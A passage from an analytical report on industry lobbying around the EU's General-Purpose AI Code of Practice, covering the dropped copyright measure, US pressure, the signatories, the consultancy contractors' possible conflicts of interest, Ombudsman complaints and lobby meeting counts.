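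Copyright was the most sensitive subject. In a document for the Swedish ministry responsible for AI, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter. The watchdogs' source at an AI governance non-profit said the industry's resistance to other measures was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Unsurprisingly, the clearest concession is in that chapter.

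The civil society letter had warned in March that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". The warning expresses the signatories' fear and is not independent evidence of pressure. Article 19, Pour Demain and Nina George of the European Writers' Council signed the letter and also contributed to the watchdogs' report. Oueslati's employer, The Future Society, signed the letter too.

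Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argued in June that some in the EU had made the big companies' signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which allowed providers to dilute the text by threatening not to sign. They thought the threat was weaker than it looked, because a company that refuses the Code is still bound by the AI Act.

The US government added to the pressure. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European governments that "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies" would be a "terrible mistake". That month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined those companies. According to a Bloomberg report that the watchdogs cite, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in late April that the Code was too burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. That letter came after the third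 draft, so it could have affected only the final text.

Benifei told Fortune that he thought the United States was applying pressure, but that giving way would never satisfy the Trump administration. Commissioners denied giving way. Virkkunen said the EU applied its technology rules fairly to companies from every country, and the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said the EU "cannot transact on human rights". No document links American pressure to a particular change in the Code.

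The chairs published no draft between March and July, and the dataset measure disappeared in that period. Nemitz and Oueslati alleged, without giving a source, that a few US companies had exclusive access to the latest text. If only those companies saw a late version, rightsholders could not have objected to the deletion before it was final. But nobody has shown that the companies asked for the deletion at that stage.

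### Who signed

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral signed the Code (European Commission, 2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made no commitments on copyright. Meta, which had threatened most openly to stay out, refused to sign despite the changes.

Benifei judged that the providers had won "important concessions". That is a fair description of what happened to the dataset measure, which the companies had opposed and the chairs first narrowed and then dropped. The providers won less on discrimination, because they still have to consider it before they can rule it out.

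## The consultants, the Ombudsman complaint and the meeting counts, June 2025 to 2026

The watchdogs also objected to the contractors that helped the AI Office run the drafting. The Commission had hired a consortium led by the French consultancy Wavestone, with the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In June 2025 the watchdogs announced they would take this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of poor administration by EU bodies and can recommend remedies but not impose them.

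### The contractors' ties to model providers

Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act. According to an earlier report, it had no model providers among its clients, but Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that it had business links with them. In 2023 Wavestone announced that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. It received a Microsoft Partner of the Year award at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office. It was also a partner of Amazon's cloud business and had worked with Google Cloud.

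The earlier report could still be literally true, because if the French companies paid Wavestone to install Copilot, Microsoft was its partner and not its client. Wavestone's incentives are much the same either way, since it earns more when more companies want Microsoft's product. Wavestone has since presented a Copilot "specialization" it received from Microsoft as proof that its partner trusts it.

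Intellera's ties come through its owner, Accenture, a much larger consultancy that bought it in April 2024, a few months before the drafting began. In early 2025 Accenture called itself "a key partner" to technology companies including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all corporate members of CEPS, each paying €15,000 to €30,000 a year. In return, members could join CEPS task forces on EU policy and give input on its research priorities.

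The watchdogs argued that consultancies can hardly be expected to advise the Commission to act against their own clients. The two consultancies plausibly have a commercial interest, but it could favour either lenient or strict rules. Both gain when businesses buy more AI services, and strict rules for model providers might slow those purchases. But strict rules also create work for a firm that sells compliance advice, as Wavestone did.

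### What the contractors did

Insiders told the watchdogs that the consortium managed relations with participants, handled external communications and prepared meetings by collecting questions and input. They said it would also review or summarise the written submissions that fed into the Code.

Of these tasks, summarising gave the contractors the most opportunity to influence the text, because the chairs had to base their drafts on the submissions. If a summary left out an argument or played it down, the chairs could have missed it. The watchdogs gave no example of this, and they did not report that any contractor wrote part of the Code.

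Wavestone declined to tell the watchdogs which tasks the consortium performed, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer their questions about conflicts of interest. The other two contractors did not reply. Five weeks after the report came out, Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that, according to the watchdogs, the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions either.

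The Commission holds documents that could settle what the contractors did. The researcher who in December 2025 requested papers on the drafting also asked for descriptions of Wavestone's and Intellera's tasks. The researcher later requested about eight documents, including the contract, a final report and reports on the progress of the chapters. It is unclear whether the Commission released them.

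### The rule on conflicting interests

As the watchdogs quote the Financial Regulation, the EU's budget rules, the Commission should reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could affect its ability to work "in an independent, impartial and objective manner". The Commission had hired the consortium under a 2022 framework contract, a standing agreement for ordering services. That contract also obliged contractors to take all necessary measures to prevent conflicts. The Commission asked bidders for the AI Office work to state whether they had a conflict of interest.

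The rule therefore depends on whether an interest could affect the work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, co-wrote a report on conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament. He told the watchdogs that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that having ties "does not necessarily and automatically mean they have a conflict of interest."

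Demmke was still uneasy about this contract and thought the consultants' ties to US technology firms could compromise their own interests as advisers. That was "not illegal" but might be a political or democratic problem, Demmke thought. Demmke wanted to know whether the consortium had declared the ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or made its own checks. Neither the Commission nor the contractors have publicly answered those questions.

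### The complaint and the BlackRock precedent

The watchdogs planned to file their complaint on 4 June 2025. Kroet reported their claim that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in digital policy, and specifically in the rules on general-purpose AI. She does not mention CEPS in this context. The watchdogs argued in the complaint that if a consultancy has a vested commercial interest, "the Commission should reject the contract". This is stricter than Demmke's reading because it treats the interest alone as enough to reject the contract.

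According to Kroet, the complaint was about the hiring of the consultants. Even if the Ombudsman had upheld it, the decision would not have settled whether the provider workshops were fair or whether the companies had weakened the Code.

Kroet also mentions a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a vested interest in the relevant market. The Commission had hired a subsidiary of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how EU banking rules should take account of environmental, social and governance risks. BlackRock was the only large investment manager among nine bidders. It bid €280,000, about half the Commission's estimate of €550,000.

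Members of the European Parliament and a civil society group complained that BlackRock managed large investments in banks and fossil fuel companies, which new rules could affect. The Commission replied that the study was largely technical and would be only one of many sources for its policy. It also said BlackRock had an internal barrier meant to keep information from the study away from its investment business.

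The European Ombudsman (2020), then Emily O'Reilly, found this insufficient. She accepted that bidders may want public contracts to build their reputation as experts. But when a bidder had a financial interest in the market that a study could affect, she saw "a clear risk" that the interest would influence its work. In her view, an information barrier could not remove that risk, because the staff doing the study would still know the company's general interests.

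O'Reilly concluded that the Commission "should have been more vigilant" but did not find maladministration. She considered the Financial Regulation's provisions on conflicts of interest "too vague to be helpful", so she did not hold the staff who awarded the contract to a stricter standard. She suggested that the Commission give its staff clearer guidelines and consider whether the regulation needed changing. The precedent therefore supports the watchdogs' concern, although the Commission formally won the case.

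### How the rules changed after BlackRock

The Commission took up both suggestions. In April 2021 it replied that it was considering changes to the Financial Regulation, including a duty for bidders to disclose conflicts, according to Agence Europe's *‘BlackRock’ case, Commission responds to European Ombudsman’s recommendations*. In August 2022 it rewrote its internal guidance to define "professional conflicting interests", set out when staff should reject a bidder because of them, and allow staff to ask bidders for more information.

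In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns about conflicts* (2023), O'Reilly found this guidance encouraging but warned that its effect would depend on how staff used it. By then the Commission had also proposed that the Financial Regulation explicitly list such interests as a ground for rejecting bidders, who would have to declare that they had none.

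The 2023 decision may be a closer parallel to the AI contract than the BlackRock case. The Commission had hired a consultancy to study whether its past merger decisions had predicted markets correctly. The consultancy had helped large companies prepare requests for merger approval, so the concern was about its clients rather than investments. After O'Reilly opened an inquiry, the Commission ended the contract because people might see the study as biased. O'Reilly then closed the case without deciding whether there had been a conflict of interest.

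These changes made it harder for the Commission to defend a careless check by pointing to vague rules. The watchdogs could also use part of O'Reilly's reasoning about BlackRock. The company had some discretion in how it summarised and presented its findings, and O'Reilly saw a risk that its policy preferences would influence those choices. The AI consortium may have had similar discretion when it summarised submissions.

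On the facts, though, the AI case looks weaker than the BlackRock one. BlackRock was to write the study itself, while the consortium supported the chairs, who wrote the Code. The consultancies' reported ties were partnerships and sales, which are less direct than managing investments in the companies affected. It's impossible to tell from the public record whether the Commission checked these ties properly.

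### No published outcome

Eighteen months after the complaint was announced, the Ombudsman does not appear to have published a case number, an inquiry or a decision. Kroet and Table.Media both reported that the watchdogs were about to file the complaint, so their articles do not confirm that they filed it. If they did, the Ombudsman may have declined to open an inquiry or handled it without publicity. The lack of a published decision is not evidence for or against a conflict of interest.

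A ruling would have come too late to affect the drafting, because the BlackRock inquiry had taken six months and the Commission published the final Code 36 days after the planned filing date.

The Ombudsman, now Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry about the Code on a different subject, energy data, on 19 February 2026 (case 3162/2025/MIK; Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). A member of the European Parliament had complained that the AI Act requires providers to keep current information on the energy used to develop their models, while the Code allegedly allows exemptions. Anjinho asked the Commission for clarity (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European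 Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

Corporate Europe Observatory has had a clearer response to another complaint, about how the Commission ensures openness in the European bodies that write harmonised standards for AI. Anjinho raised the matter with the Commission's president in September 2025, in a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. On 27 November 2026, apparently in the same case, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Following the standards can give model providers a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not.

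In June 2026, both watchdogs joined Transparency International EU and The Good Lobby in a letter about possible conflicts of interest involving the Commission's new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Anjinho opened an inquiry into the appointment on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

### Counting lobby meetings

In October 2025 the two watchdogs published a broader study of technology lobbying in Brussels. They put the digital industry's declared spending on lobbying the EU at €151 million a year. They counted 146 lobby meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025. AI was the most frequent subject.

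They summed this up as three meetings a day. The two counts add up to 378 meetings, or about two for each of the 181 days from January to June. The average is 2.9 across the 129 weekdays in that period, and it rises slightly above three only when public holidays are also left out. The Commission accounted for just over one meeting per weekday.

The period covers the last months of drafting, from the end of comments on the second draft to just before the final Code, so some of the meetings on AI may have been about the Code. But the totals include every subject the industry lobbied on, and a meeting on AI could have been about other parts of the AI Act or public investment in AI.

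More than 60% of the meetings were with members of the European Parliament, who had no formal role in writing or approving the Code. They could press the Commission, as the AI Act's negotiators did in March 2025, but companies had more direct ways to try to change a draft.

A count of meetings with the Commission and Parliament misses several of those routes. It would not include Alexander Peukert's nine one-to-one meetings with AI developers, because Peukert was an independent expert and not an official. It would also leave out the papers Google sent to German ministries, as well as emails and phone calls, and it depends on officials and politicians publishing their meetings. The figures are useful evidence of how often the industry met EU policymakers, but they can't measure how much contact it had over the Code.

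The spending figure has similar limits. Organisations declare their own budgets in the Transparency Register, and the €151 million covers the whole digital industry, including companies that don't develop general-purpose AI models. It shows what the industry could afford, which is relevant to civil society's complaint about its own lack of staff, but not how much anyone spent on the Code.

The study's total also can't easily be compared with Corporate Europe Observatory's earlier count of 97 Commission meetings in 2023. The earlier count covered only meetings about AI, with both companies and civil society, so the difference between the two totals does not measure growth in lobbying.

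### Access to records after the Code

The Commission was more open about its next code, on labelling AI-generated content. The watchdogs had asked for this kind of openness, but there is no public evidence that their criticism caused it.

Records of the earlier Code remained harder to get. The Commission should have replied to the researcher's December 2025 request within 15 working days. It extended the deadline, missed the new one and, on 10 February 2026, proposed limiting the request to 15 documents. The researcher objected that the law sets no such limit and asked for more than 1,000, most of them participants' comments on the drafts. The Commission later sent three replies with 17 attachments in total.
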